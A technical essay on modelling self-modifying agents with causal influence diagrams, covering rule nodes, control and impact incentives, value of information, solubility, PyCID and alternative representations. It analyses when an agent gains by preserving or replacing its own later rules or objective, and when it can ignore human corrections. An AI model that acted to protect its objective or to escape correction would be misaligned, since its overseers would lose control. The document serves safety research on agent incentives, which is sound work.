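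The decision theory an agent follows also affects whether it gains by modifying itself. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, ordinary causal and evidential agents expect about $11,000. If they could commit in advance to taking only the million-dollar box when they see it is full, they would expect $990,010, so they would pay up to about $979,000 to be able to do so. An updateless agent already expects $990,010 and gains nothing from the commitment.

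The same is true of the onlooker in the matching problem, if the onlooker can also predict the rule of an agent that is free to choose, and pays 0.8 for "always a" whether or not the agent has installed it. As before, a causal agent that stays free copies at step 2 and gets 1, so it installs "always a" to get 1.2. An updateless causal agent can follow "always a" without installing it and get 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so it doesn't modify itself. The payment depends on R2 for the first agent and on mech(X2) for the second, so the modeller needs a path to the payment from each node to cover both agents.

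If a prediction that the agent sees before acting depended on the action, the graph would contain a loop, and the agent could make the predictor wrong every time by taking one box only when the million was missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's rule. Similarly, if somebody predicts what the agent will install and tells the agent before step 1, the prediction has to depend on mech(X1), because an arrow from R2 to the prediction would create a loop through X1 back to R2.

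## Reading incentives from the enlarged graph

Adding a rule node to the graph lets an analyst ask whether the agent gains by influencing its own later rule. The usual tool is the *instrumental control incentive*, an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its expected utility. A second tool, the value of information, measures what an agent gains by observing something before it decides. Both can be tested for using only the graph, but these tests reveal little about rule nodes. The calculations for the matching problem and the variations on the combination lock below are new.

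### A formula and a path test

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the incentive for a diagram with a single decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for some alternative action d, the following holds under every optimal policy π*:

E[U with X changed to X(d) | obs, π*] ≠ E[U | obs, π*].

U is the agent's total utility, "obs" is what the agent has observed, and X(d) is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. To calculate the left side, the analyst lets the agent act optimally, changes X to X(d), and leaves alone everything that doesn't depend on X.

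Their example is an algorithm that chooses posts to show a user and tries to get clicks. The posts attract clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The left side is then the number of clicks on the posts the algorithm actually shows, from a user with the opinions that different posts would have produced. If this differs from the actual number, there is an incentive on the user's opinions. There can't be one on the opinions the user started with, because the algorithm can't influence them, or on side effects that don't influence clicks.

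A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X(d) is the same as X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X has no effect on utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal whatever numbers the modeller puts in.

To prove the other direction, Everitt and colleagues choose the numbers themselves, letting each variable on the path copy the one before it and setting everything else to 0. Action 1 then gives a utility of 1, and changing X to the value it would have had under action 0 reduces this to 0. This proves that some model with the graph has the incentive, but the modeller's own model may not. The test can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive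 is. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it.

Even a negative result depends on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey describes a Q-learning program whose action affects the next state and, through it, the reward. If the agent is the whole program, the graph has a path through the next state, so an incentive is possible. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated reward, the utility is that estimate, which depends directly on the current state and the action. The path then disappears, although the physical system hasn't changed. Similarly, a program in the matching problem might look up "off: 2, on: 1" in a table and leave the switch off, which protects its rule even though no path runs through R2 to the numbers in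 the table.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one of them can depend on the rules it follows at the others. Carey therefore fixes the rules at the other decisions and applies the original definition to the resulting one-decision diagram. The analyst can require the incentive to exist for all choices of the other rules or for at least one, and can take those rules from any policy or only from optimal ones. This gives four versions, listed from strongest to weakest.

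| Version | The incentive exists when the other rules come from |
|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | Every policy |
| A-optimal | Every optimal policy |
| E-optimal | At least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | At least one policy |

Each version implies the ones below it.

Carey illustrates these incentives with a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. The agent sets one digit at each of two decisions and earns 1 if the lock opens. Every optimal policy sets the first digit to 9. The second digit then determines whether the lock opens, so there is an A-optimal incentive on it. If the agent sets the first digit to 8, the second makes no difference, so there is no A-pre-optimal incentive.

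Other locks with the same graph separate the remaining versions.

| What the lock pays | Strongest incentive on the second digit |
|---|---|
| 1 if the second digit is 9, whatever the first is | A-pre-optimal |
| 1 for 9, 9 | A-optimal |
| 1 for 9, 9 and 1 for 8 followed by any digit | E-optimal |
| 1 for 9, 9 and 2 for 8 followed by any digit | E-pre-optimal |

In the last lock, every optimal policy starts with 8, so the second digit matters only to an agent that has already made a mistake.

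Carey shows that the path test can still rule out all four versions at once. The analyst turns the other decisions into chance nodes and looks for a path from the remaining decision through the variable to a utility node. If no such path exists, no choice of rules for the other decisions can produce an incentive.

### When a decision changes the other rules

Carey's method requires the analyst to fix the other rules before studying a decision, but a self-modifying agent's decision can change one of those rules. Suppose the analyst adds the switch to the options at X1 in the original diagram for the matching problem and fixes the rule at X2 as "copy". No path leads from X1 to U2, so the test rules out any incentive at X1 that concerns step 2. But the agent loses 1 at step 2 if it throws the switch. Fixing the rule as "invert" doesn't help, because the switch still has no effect in the diagram.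 In both cases the analyst has made the ignorant forecast, in which modifications change nothing.

Adding R2 solves this problem. In the computed wiring, X1 is the only decision, so the analyst has no other rules to fix. In the override wiring, the analyst fixes the rule that the later self follows when it is free to choose, while R2 remains a chance node that X1 can change.

### The same graph for preserving and replacing a rule

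The rule node brings a new problem, however. If the agent cares about step 2, the graph contains the path

X1 → R2 → X2 → U2,

and the test always allows an incentive on R2. The analyst learns nothing by running it.

Calculating the formula isn't enough to predict what the agent will do either. The table shows three versions of the switch in the computed wiring. All three have the same graph, and the agent always copies at step 1. The last column gives the value of the left side of the formula, with R2 changed to the rule that the other switch position would have produced.

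| Rule if off | Rule if on | What the agent does | Expected total | Total with R2 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Invert | Leaves the switch off | 2 | 1 |
| Invert | Copy | Throws the switch | 2 | 1 |
| Always a | Always b | Either | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first agent preserves its rule and the second replaces it, but the formula gives the same two numbers for both. The third agent has no incentive to influence R2, although the path is still in the graph. With four possible rules for each switch position, there are 16 versions of the switch. The agent preserves its rule in 5 of them, replaces it in 5, and has no reason to prefer either position in 6.

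Carey's four versions don't distinguish the two kinds of agent either. In the override wiring, suppose the agent at step 1 can install any of the four rules at a penalty of 0.1. If the later self's own rule is "copy", the agent installs nothing and gets 2. If that rule is "always a", the agent installs "copy" and gets 1.9. Whatever the later self's rule is, changing R2 to "invert" would reduce the payoff at step 2 to 0. Even the A-pre-optimal incentive, the strongest of the four versions, therefore exists both when the agent preserves the later rule and when it replaces it.

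The earlier result did distinguish the two. It showed that a considering agent can only have the goal of preserving its reward function, but it relied on three assumptions about the reward function, and the path test uses none of them.

To tell the cases apart, the analyst has to compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline, as Carey's *impact incentive* does. The analyst chooses a baseline policy and a measure of distance, and the incentive exists if every optimal policy moves the variable, on average, by more than some threshold from its baseline value. In the matching problem, the natural baseline is to copy at step 1 and leave the switch off. The distance can be set to 0 if R2 holds the same rule as in the baseline and 1 otherwise. It is then 0 for the agent that preserves its rule and 1 for the agent that replaces it, so only the second agent has an impact incentive.

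An impact incentive also covers side effects. If throwing the switch in the third version saved the agent 0.1 in effort, the agent would throw it, changing its rule from "always a" to "always b". R2 would then have an impact incentive but no instrumental control incentive, because the agent gains from the saving and not from the new rule. When R2 has more than two possible values, the analyst can check whether the change of rule is only a side effect by letting d be the action that leaves the rule alone. If the two sides of the formula still differ, the change of rule itself affects the agent's utility.

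Like the instrumental control incentive, the impact incentive has a graphical test. It requires only that the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision. R2 and U2 are always downstream of X1, so this test can't rule anything out either, and the analyst needs the numbers.

### Designs without a path through the rule

The path test is more useful for checking designs meant to give the agent no incentive to influence its later rules. *MONA* applies it to each action in turn. An ordinary reinforcement learner can have incentives over every later state and reward. A MONA agent tries to maximise only its immediate reward and an approval score, so the test rules out incentives over later states and rewards.

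Similarly, an agent in the matching problem that counts only U1 when it acts at step 1 has no path through R2 to its utility. This remains true with approval added, as long as the supervisor judges the action itself. If the supervisor inspected the installed rule before approving, the graph would contain X1 → R2 → approval, and the agent could again have an incentive on R2.

Carey also discusses *path-specific objectives*, which score the agent as though a sensitive variable were beyond its influence. For example, designers could reward the recommendation algorithm for the clicks it would have received if the posts had not changed the user's opinions. In the matching problem, a path-specific objective could score step 2 as though R2 were always "copy". The agent would then expect a score of 2 whether or not it threw the switch, so it would have no incentive to influence R2.

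But this doesn't protect the rule. Carey notes that such an objective works only if the variable is robust to unintentional influence, which R2 is not. If throwing the switch saves effort, the agent throws it and then names the wrong letter at step 2, just as the ignoring agent did after changing its reward function.

These conclusions apply to a single agent. If the later self has different goals, the modeller must represent the two selves as separate agents, and Carey leaves a full analysis to future work. He expects the single-agent test to give both false positives and false negatives in that case. Another agent's goals limit what it will do, which could rule out an incentive that the test allows. If the other agent can observe and respond to the first agent's policy, it could also create an incentive along a route that the graph doesn't show.

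### Value of information over several decisions

The modeller may also want to know whether a later self would benefit from learning what an earlier self changed. The value of an observation is the best expected utility with the information link minus the best expected utility without it. In the matching problem, seeing one letter is worth 0.5. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, explain why this matters for safety. If a human's corrections reach an agent only through observations with no value, some optimal policy ignores them.

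The graphical test relies on *d-separation*, a set of rules for when paths in a graph can carry information. A node in the middle of a path usually blocks it if the agent knows the node's value. The exception is a node that two arrows on the path point into, which blocks the path unless the agent knows its value or the value of something downstream of it.

An information link is *nonrequisite* if the agent's action and its other observations at that decision block every path from the observed node to the utilities the decision can affect. The analyst removes nonrequisite links one at a time, rechecking the rest after each removal, until only requisite links remain. The order of removal doesn't affect the final graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the removed links have no value in any model with the original graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that each remaining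 link from a chance node has positive value in at least one such model. The criterion is therefore complete, meaning that no test based on the graph alone could rule out more of these links.

Both results require a *soluble* diagram, one in which the analyst can optimise the decisions one at a time in some order. To test for this, the analyst temporarily gives each decision an extra parent that holds its decision rule, then chooses an order for the decisions. At each decision, the agent's observations and action must block every path from the rules of earlier decisions to the utilities that the current decision can affect. The diagram is soluble if at least one order meets this condition at every decision.

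An agent that never forgets always passes, and one that forgets a great deal may pass too. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods. In the second period, the consumer needs to know only how much money is available, not how much they spent before, so an analyst can use backward induction.

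Proving that a link can have value is harder with several decisions, because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. In an example from van Merwijk and colleagues, an agent observes the same coin at two decisions, and the first decision can affect the payoff only through the second. If the agent earns 1 when its second action matches the coin, it can ignore the coin at the first decision.

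The proof adds two hidden random bits so that the first decision matters. The first action selects which bit the agent sees at the second decision, and the second action names a position and guesses the bit there. The agent earns 1 for a correct guess and another 1 if the position it names matches the coin. To be sure of both points, the agent has to see the coin at the first decision and select the matching position. If it can't see the coin at the first decision, it can earn at most 1.75 on average.

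The theorem doesn't cover links from one decision to another. In a graph with arrows D → D′, D → U and D′ → U, the criterion keeps the link from D to D′, even though the link has no value, because the agent can decide its first action in advance and choose its second accordingly. In the matching problem, the theorem therefore doesn't cover a link from X1 to X2, though it does cover one from R2 to X2, because R2 is a chance node.

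### Diagrams that are not soluble

No complete criterion exists for insoluble diagrams. Carey and colleagues give an example in which the agent sees a coin Z at its first decision, X. At its second decision, X′, it sees only what it did at X, and it earns 1 if X′ matches Z. The agent earns 1 by copying the coin at X and repeating that action at X′. If it can't remember X, it earns 0.5. Remembering X therefore adds 0.5, because the first action carries information about the coin.

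Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion can identify some worthless observations in insoluble diagrams, but nobody knows whether it finds every observation that the graph can show to be worthless. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs that includes the coin example. They tried to extend the proof to the other conditions but ran into an obstacle they call the superimposition problem.

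To prove that an observation can have value, Carey and colleagues need a model in which the agent can't get the same information another way. In one graph, they add noise to the other observations. The agent then earns 10.99 if it sees a certain bit at a certain decision, and at most 10.95 if it doesn't. But when they add two more decisions to the graph, the agent can mix the bit into the values those decisions pass on, then recover it by comparing them. It earns the new maximum of 11 without observing the bit directly, so the observation has no value in that model. They conclude that a complete criterion will need new insights. Installed rules give a self-modifying agent another way to pass on information.

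No complete criterion appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), studies decision trees instead of influence diagrams. It fixes the tree and its chance probabilities and finds the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the agent's expected payoff, across all nonnegative payoffs. For a buyer who can't tell a good used car from an equally likely bad one, the factor for an inspection is 2. The factor is also 2 for the letter in one step of the matching problem, because seeing it raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1.

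Berker and colleagues also prove that these values are hard to compute. For an agent with perfect recall, deciding whether perfect information reaches a given value is NP-complete. Programs can often solve such problems in practice, despite a bad worst case. For an agent that forgets, the corresponding question about restoring its memory is in a class that researchers believe is harder. Neither result provides the missing graphical criterion, which would have to cover every set of probabilities that fits a graph.

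### Telling the later self what changed

In the computed wiring, the matching problem has only one decision, so the diagram is soluble and there is no later decision to inform. In the override wiring, the problem has two decisions, and whether the diagram is soluble depends on what the later self can see.

Suppose first that the later self sees only O2. Write Π1 and Π2 for the extra parents that hold the rules at X1 and X2. The analyst has two possible orders to check:

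1. With X1 first, the agent's observation and action at X2 must block every path from Π1 to U2. They don't block Π1 → X1 → R2 → A2 → U2, because the later self doesn't know R2.
2. With X2 first, the agent's observation and action at X1 must block every path from Π2 to U1 and U2. They don't block Π2 → X2 → A2 → U2.

Both orders fail, so the diagram is insoluble. If the modeller adds an information link from R2 to X2, the later self knows R2, which blocks the path in the first order. No other path connects Π1 to U2, so the diagram becomes soluble. A link from X1 to X2 would also make it soluble.

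A small change to the switch shows what can go wrong without the link. Suppose the switch swaps whatever letter the later self chooses, and throwing it saves 0.1 in effort. The agent copies at step 1, and its expected total depends on the other two choices.

| Switch | Later self copies | Later self inverts |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 2 | 1 |
| On | 1.1 | 2.1 |

An analyst who starts in the top left corner and improves one rule at a time gets stuck there, because the best policy changes both rules and changing either one alone lowers the total. With the link, the analyst can solve X2 first. The later self copies if the switch is off and inverts if it is on, so it earns 1 either way, and the agent at step 1 throws the switch to get 2.1. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* describes similar limits in two existing solvers. One assumes perfect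 recall, and the other can't guarantee the best policy for some diagrams with limited memory.

The link has no value to the agent in this example, since the best total is 2.1 with or without it. It can become valuable if R2 can change by chance. The link is worth 0.2 with the earlier fault that swaps the chosen letter, but nothing with the fault that replaces the rule with "invert". The graph is the same for both faults, and the criterion of van Merwijk and colleagues keeps the link, which means only that the link could have value.

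A modeller therefore shouldn't add the link just to make the diagram soluble. If the real agent can't tell that something has changed its rule, a modeller who includes the link could overestimate how well the agent will do.

More decisions require more links. With three decisions and separately changeable rules, the agent at step 2 needs to see the current rules for steps 2 and 3, since its best choice may depend on what happens at step 3. If the letters at different steps are unrelated, one link from each rule node to the next decision is enough to make the diagram soluble. For ten decisions, that means 45 links if the rules can be changed separately, or 9 if a single rule passes from each step to the next.

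If the letters are related, these links may not be enough. In the earlier case, O2 always equals O1 but the agent sees neither letter at step 2. The agent can install "always a" after an a and leave its later self free after a b, and the later self names b whenever it is free. Installing the rule loses 0.1 half the time, so step 2 is worth 0.95. The opposite arrangement, where the agent installs "always b" after a b and the later self names a when free, is worth the same. But if the agent follows the first arrangement and the later self names a when free, step 2 is worth only 0.45.

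The later self can't tell which arrangement is in use from seeing that R2 is "free", so its best rule still depends on the rule at step 1. In the graph, this dependence appears as the path Π1 → X1 ← O1 → O2 → U2. Two arrows meet at X1, and R2 is downstream of it, so knowing R2 opens the path, as does remembering X1. A link from either letter to X2 would make the diagram soluble, but then the later self could name the right letter, and the agent would have no reason to install anything.

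## Checking the graph and making it smaller

Everything an analyst reads from a diagram depends on its arrows being right. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues give two conditions that an accurate diagram should meet:

- The graph has a directed path from X to Y if and only if somebody who changed X from outside could change Y by doing so.
- If X and Y are statistically dependent given the values of some other nodes, those nodes don't d-separate X from Y.

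Many graphs can meet both conditions for the same problem, so a modeller can often shrink a diagram without making it wrong. The examples and counts for the matching problem below are new.

### Testing the arrows around a rule node

In the computed wiring, the switch acts along the path X1 → R2 → X2 → U2. Suppose a modeller infers the graph from training records in which the agent throws the switch 90% of the time after seeing an a and 10% of the time after seeing a b. R2 is usually "invert" after an a, so the modeller draws the arrow into R2 from O1 instead of X1.

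The first check shows the mistake, because forcing the switch on changes R2 to "invert" even though the modeller's graph has no directed path from X1 to R2.

The second check catches it too. In the wrong graph, O1 d-separates X1 from R2, so once we know that the first letter was a, R2 should not depend on the position of the switch. The rule should be "invert" 90% of the time whether the switch is on or off. In the records, it is always "invert" when the switch is on and never when it is off.

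The second check would miss the mistake if the agent always threw the switch after an a and never after a b. The records would then fit both graphs, and only forcing the switch would show which was right. In their paper on agent incentives from the same year, Everitt and colleagues cite Meek's result that nodes connected in a graph are dependent under almost all probability distributions. But a deterministic agent with a reliable switch has probability tables containing only 0s and 1s, and such cases can easily be among the exceptions.

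The word "could" in the first condition also matters for rule nodes. If R2 is "always a", changing O2 has no effect on X2, so a modeller who tested only this version of the agent might delete the arrow from O2 to X2. The arrow has to stay because changing O2 affects X2 when R2 is "copy".

Neither condition catches every unnecessary arrow. Suppose the modeller uses the override wiring, gives the later self a link from R2, and adds an arrow from X1 straight to A2, the letter the agent actually names. X1 already has a path to A2 through R2, so the diagram passes the first check. The modeller can catch the extra arrow only by holding A2's other parents fixed and seeing that changing X1 no longer changes A2. The extra arrow opens a path around R2 and makes a soluble diagram insoluble.

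### What PyCID can check

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library for analysing causal influence diagrams. The modeller enters the arrows, marks the decision and utility nodes, and supplies the probabilities. PyCID can then find paths, test for d-separation, calculate the effects of interventions, and find optimal policies or equilibria. It also draws a *relevance graph*, which shows which decisions are strategically relevant to each other. A loop in this graph means that an agent's decisions can't be solved one at a time. The override wiring produces such a loop when the later self can't see R2.

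PyCID can't check whether the arrows match the real system. If the modeller enters an incorrect arrow from O1 to R2, the program will calculate its results from an incorrect graph. The modeller has to get the real system's responses from experiments or records and compare them with PyCID's results.

PyCID's incentive tests also cover only diagrams with one decision, so they work for the matching problem in the computed wiring but not in the override wiring. Fox and colleagues listed incentives with several decisions and numerical calculations of instrumental control incentives as likely extensions. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page for version 0.8.2 still describes the incentive analysis as being for single-decision diagrams. According to GitPedia's *Pycid* page, updated in May 2026, that version came out in September 2023 and was still the latest.

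Large rule nodes also take up a lot of memory, because PyCID turns the modeller's formulas into probability tables. In the four-step matching problem where each rule installs the entire next rule, X1 has 32,768 possible values and R2 has 16,384. The table for R2 alone would have about 537 million entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

### Merging nodes

The simplest way to shrink a graph is to replace several nodes with one that holds all their values. Rules that are in force at the same time are good candidates. A diagram with ten decisions and rules that can be changed separately has 45 rule nodes. If the modeller merges all the rules remaining after each action into one node, the diagram has nine.

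The merged nodes have many more values. The node after the first action holds nine rules, so if each rule has one of four names, the node has 4⁹ = 262,144 possible values. The analyst also can no longer see which rule an action changes. A patch for step 2 and a patch for step 3 act through the same node, just as merging the reward function with the state hides the difference between tampering and doing the task.

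The modeller can't merge X1 and X2 into one node for the agent's letters, because that node would have an arrow to R2 and another back from it, forming a loop. Merging O2 with R2 is allowed in the override wiring, but it changes what the later self knows. With an information link from the merged node, the later self would see both the letter and the installed rule, and without the link it would see neither.

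### Summing over a node's values

A modeller can also remove a node by averaging over its possible values, which statisticians call *marginalising out* the variable. In the computed wiring, removing R2 leaves an arrow from X1 to X2, with the probabilities

P(X2 | X1, O2) = Σ P(R2 = r | X1) × P(X2 | R2 = r, O2),

where the sum runs over the rules r. The graph predicts the same letters as before, but it no longer contains the rule, so an analyst can't intervene on it.

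Everitt and colleagues do something similar in their diagram of *reward modelling*, in which people give feedback on an agent's behaviour and a model trained on that feedback supplies the rewards. They leave out the reward model and draw arrows from the feedback directly to the rewards. But they can't leave out the node for people's preferences, because these influence every piece of feedback and the graph couldn't otherwise account for the correlation between pieces of feedback.

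A hidden common cause can make the same difference to a rule node. Suppose the machine running the agent is hot half the time, and the heat affects both the letter and the rule at step 2:

| Machine | Chance that O2 is b | Chance that an unlocked rule becomes "always a" |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cool | 0.2 | 0 |

Overall, the two letters are equally likely and the fault has a probability of 0.2. The fault occurs only when the machine is hot, and "always a" is then right only 20% of the time. Leaving the rule unlocked is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, while locking it is worth 0.9, so the agent should lock it. If the modeller removes the heat and treats the letter and the fault as independent, leaving the rule unlocked appears to be worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the agent appears to have no reason to prefer either option.

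The modeller could reproduce the correlation by drawing an arrow from O2 to R2 and making the fault more likely when O2 is b. The probabilities would be right, but the graph would fail the first check. In the graph, forcing O2 to be b would raise the chance of the fault from 0.2 to 0.32, but in reality it would not affect the rule.

R2 can itself be a common cause of two outcomes. Suppose the onlooker pays for a visible "always a", but an attempt to install this rule fails a quarter of the time and leaves the agent free to copy O2. When O2 is b, an agent with the installed rule names a and gets the payment, while a free agent names b and doesn't. If the modeller removes R2 and gives the payment and the letter separate tables, the graph predicts that in this case the agent will name b and still get paid with probability 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19% of the time, when in fact this never happens.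 The expected total is still correct because it is a sum of utilities, but the graph wrongly predicts which outcomes occur together.

If the later self observes R2, removing the node also removes information the agent may need. For example, that information was worth 0.2 with the fault that swaps the chosen letter.

### Fixing the later rules in advance

Another way to simplify the problem is to fill in policies for the later decisions so that only one decision remains. Everitt and colleagues cite Shachter for this technique. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) uses the same step to predict what other agents will do. It models a decision maker with an influence diagram, solves the diagram, and turns the resulting decision rules into ordinary probability tables.

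Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, distinguishes three things that dependence can mean when some variables are decisions:

- **Responsiveness:** the choice affects another variable.
- **Materiality:** observing a variable before the decision changes the choice and improves it.
- **Ordinary dependence:** the variables are statistically dependent when the agent makes every decision optimally.

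Only the last of these assumes that every decision already has a rule. So to compare a graph's conditional independences with data, a modeller needs to know or assume which rules produced the data.

In the override wiring, the modeller can fix X2 as "copy" and then sum over it. A2 then applies the installed rule, or "copy" if there isn't one. This turns the override wiring into the computed wiring with "copy" as the default. For the three-step matching problem, doing this at both later steps reduces the diagram from 13 nodes to 11 and leaves only the decision at step 1, provided the modeller also fixes what the later selves install.

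The result depends on which rule the modeller fills in. In the earlier example where the switch swaps the later self's letter and saves effort, the agent leaves the switch off if the rule is "copy" and turns it on if the rule is "invert". If the later self can see the switch, the modeller should fill in a rule that covers both positions.

A fixed rule also doesn't adapt. If the analyst changes U2 to reward mismatches, the filled-in later self keeps copying until the analyst solves for its rule again.

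### When an earlier outcome changes the graph

Some self-modifications change which variables exist, not just the contents of a rule node. For example, an agent might install a new sensor, copy itself or delete itself. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that causal influence diagrams are limited in this respect, because each diagram has one fixed set of nodes and arrows.

A modeller can work around this by drawing everything that might exist. Suppose the agent at step 1 can install software that chooses a letter using a camera, C2, instead of O2. X2 then needs arrows from both C2 and O2, although each rule uses only one of them. The table for X2 can specify that "copy" ignores the camera, but the arrow stays in the graph whatever the value of R2. A test that uses only the graph therefore can't account for cases where the camera has no effect.

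If the agent can create copies of itself, the graph grows much faster. Suppose every agent can make one copy per step. There could be two agents at step 2, four at step 3 and 512 at step 10, so a ten-step diagram needs 1,023 nodes for their actions. If the first agent never copies itself, only ten of those nodes represent actions that occur.

It can also be tricky to model a system that starts out agent-like and becomes less goal-directed through self-modification or accidental damage, as Everitt and colleagues note. They justify using decision nodes by taking the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as an agent because doing so predicts its behaviour well. After a modification, treating the system as an agent may no longer predict well.

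The override wiring handles the extreme case, in which an installed rule replaces the later self's choice entirely. But a damaged system might still pursue its goal badly or only some of the time. The modeller can add random errors to A2 but has to specify them, because the diagram's theory of optimal choice doesn't predict them.

### Using a game tree

A game tree handles changes of structure more naturally because each branch can lead to different later decisions and outcomes. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) describes how to convert any multi-agent influence diagram into a game tree. Each branching point belongs to an agent or to chance, each branch is a possible choice or outcome, and each path ends with the agents' utilities. An *information set* is a group of points that an agent can't tell apart when it chooses, and it corresponds to one combination of observations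 in the diagram.

Suppose the agent in the two-step matching problem can shut itself down after naming its first letter. There are four combinations of first letter and action. If the agent shuts down, the tree stops there, which gives four paths. If it continues, each combination leads to four more at step 2, which gives 16. The tree has 20 paths and needs no dummy nodes or "no action" values.

The price is size. Without self-modification, each step has two letters and two actions, so the three-step matching problem has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths. Now suppose the agent at steps 1 and 2 also installs one of the four action rules for the next step. The tree grows as follows:

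1. At step 1, there are two letters, two actions and four rules to install, so there are 16 branches.
2. At step 2, the installed rule determines the action, but there are still two letters and four rules to install, so each branch splits into eight.
3. At step 3, the installed rule again determines the action, so each branch splits only by letter.

This gives 16 × 8 × 2 = 256 paths. The corresponding diagram has 12 nodes: the original nine, two rule nodes and a decision node for what the agent installs at step 2.

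| Steps | Paths without installation | Paths with installation | Nodes in the diagram with installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 7 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 536,870,912 | 47 |

The tree also makes limited memory harder to see. In the original three-step problem, the agent at step 3 sees only the current letter. The diagram represents this with one information link, while the tree has 32 branching points at that step, which the modeller has to group into two information sets of 16. And the tree has no causal arrows, so the path tests for incentives don't apply. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues suggested working out incentives for decision trees and game trees in future research.

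### A separate diagram for each version of the agent

Gal and Pfeffer take a different approach, linking several influence diagrams into a *network of influence diagrams*. Each diagram, or *block*, represents a mental model of the situation, and one block usually represents reality. A *Mod node* specifies which block an agent uses to make a decision, or which block somebody believes the agent uses.

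In the main example, two baseball managers each receive advice from experts. Each manager thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the other will follow the advice and a 0.3 probability that the other will work out the best response. A separate block models following the advice, with the manager's decision as a chance node with a fixed rule. The Mod node assigns the two probabilities.

An agent can also be wrong about how it makes its own decisions. Gal and Pfeffer therefore distinguish an agent's *best-response* strategy, which is what it should do given its beliefs about others, from its *actually played* strategy, which may come from another block.

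This is useful for an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification. Suppose throwing the switch in the matching problem is a separate decision that saves 0.1 in effort and makes the agent invert at step 2. The modeller draws two blocks:

- In the planning block, the switch doesn't affect the later rule, so throwing it appears to be worth 2.1 and leaving it off is worth 2.
- In the main block, the switch does change the later rule, so throwing it is worth 1.1.

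A Mod node in the main block specifies that the agent uses the planning block to decide about the switch. The best response in the main block is to leave the switch off, but the agent throws it. The network therefore shows both the agent's mistaken plan and its real consequences, which would otherwise require separate diagrams.

A modeller could go further and draw one block for each version of the agent. Other nodes can influence a Mod node, so X1 could determine which block the agent uses at step 2. The Mod node would then replace R2. Each block could also have its own variables, so only the version that uses a camera would need a camera node. However, every block that the Mod node can select has to contain the decision, so an agent that can delete itself would still need a dummy action.

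Another problem is that the rules for converting a network into a single diagram give each block its own copy of a chance node such as O2 without connecting the copies. If the rewired version inverts its own copy of the letter, the result matches the real letter half the time, so step 2 appears to be worth 1/2 instead of 0. The modeller would have to connect the copies to fix this. The problem doesn't arise in the baseball example, because the experts give the same advice whichever team is leading.

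Gal and Pfeffer also forbid *self-loops*, in which an agent in one block models itself as using another block, which leads back to the first through the agent's model of itself. Such a loop would produce a loop in the converted diagram. If an agent can switch from "Steady" to "Broken" and back, the modeller therefore needs separate blocks for the same version at different steps.

Multi-agent influence diagrams can represent everything these networks can, and analysts solve a network by converting it into such a diagram. The size of the converted diagram is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. Separate blocks can make a model easier to draw and understand, but analysts must still solve the converted diagram. Everitt and colleagues also list incentives in these networks as future work. One block per version is therefore most useful when the versions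 have different beliefs or use different variables. If they differ only in their rules, a rule node is simpler.

### Choosing a representation

The sizes in the table below are for the three-step matching problem unless marked otherwise. The rows with rule nodes assume that one rule passes from each step to the next.

| Option | When to use it | Size | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diagram | Self-modification can't affect the result | 9 nodes | What is the best policy, and what is each observation worth? |
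| Rule nodes, computed wiring | Installed or default rules determine later actions | 11 nodes | What does the first action gain by changing a later rule? |
| Rule nodes, override wiring | The later self can still choose unless something overrides it | 13 nodes | What would the later self choose, and what would it gain by knowing more? |
| Mechanised graph | The analyst wants to change the process that sets a variable | 22 nodes (computed) or 26 (override) | How would the agent adapt if it knew about the change? |
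| Separate selves | The agent's objective can change | 15 nodes | Would an earlier self protect its objective? |
| Merged rule nodes | It doesn't matter which later rule changes | 9 rule nodes instead of 45 for ten separately changeable decisions | What happens if the remaining rules change together? |
| Rule nodes summed out | Nobody reads or intervenes on the rules, and removing them hides no common cause | 9 nodes | How does an earlier action affect later ones? |
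| Later rules fixed in advance | The analyst knows how the later selves will act | 11 to 13 nodes, with one decision | What incentives does the remaining decision create? |
| Game tree | Earlier outcomes change which choices exist | 64 paths, or 256 with installed rules | What happens after each possible sequence of events? |
| Network of influence diagrams | Versions of the agent have different beliefs or variables | At least one block per version | How does what the agent does differ from its best response? |
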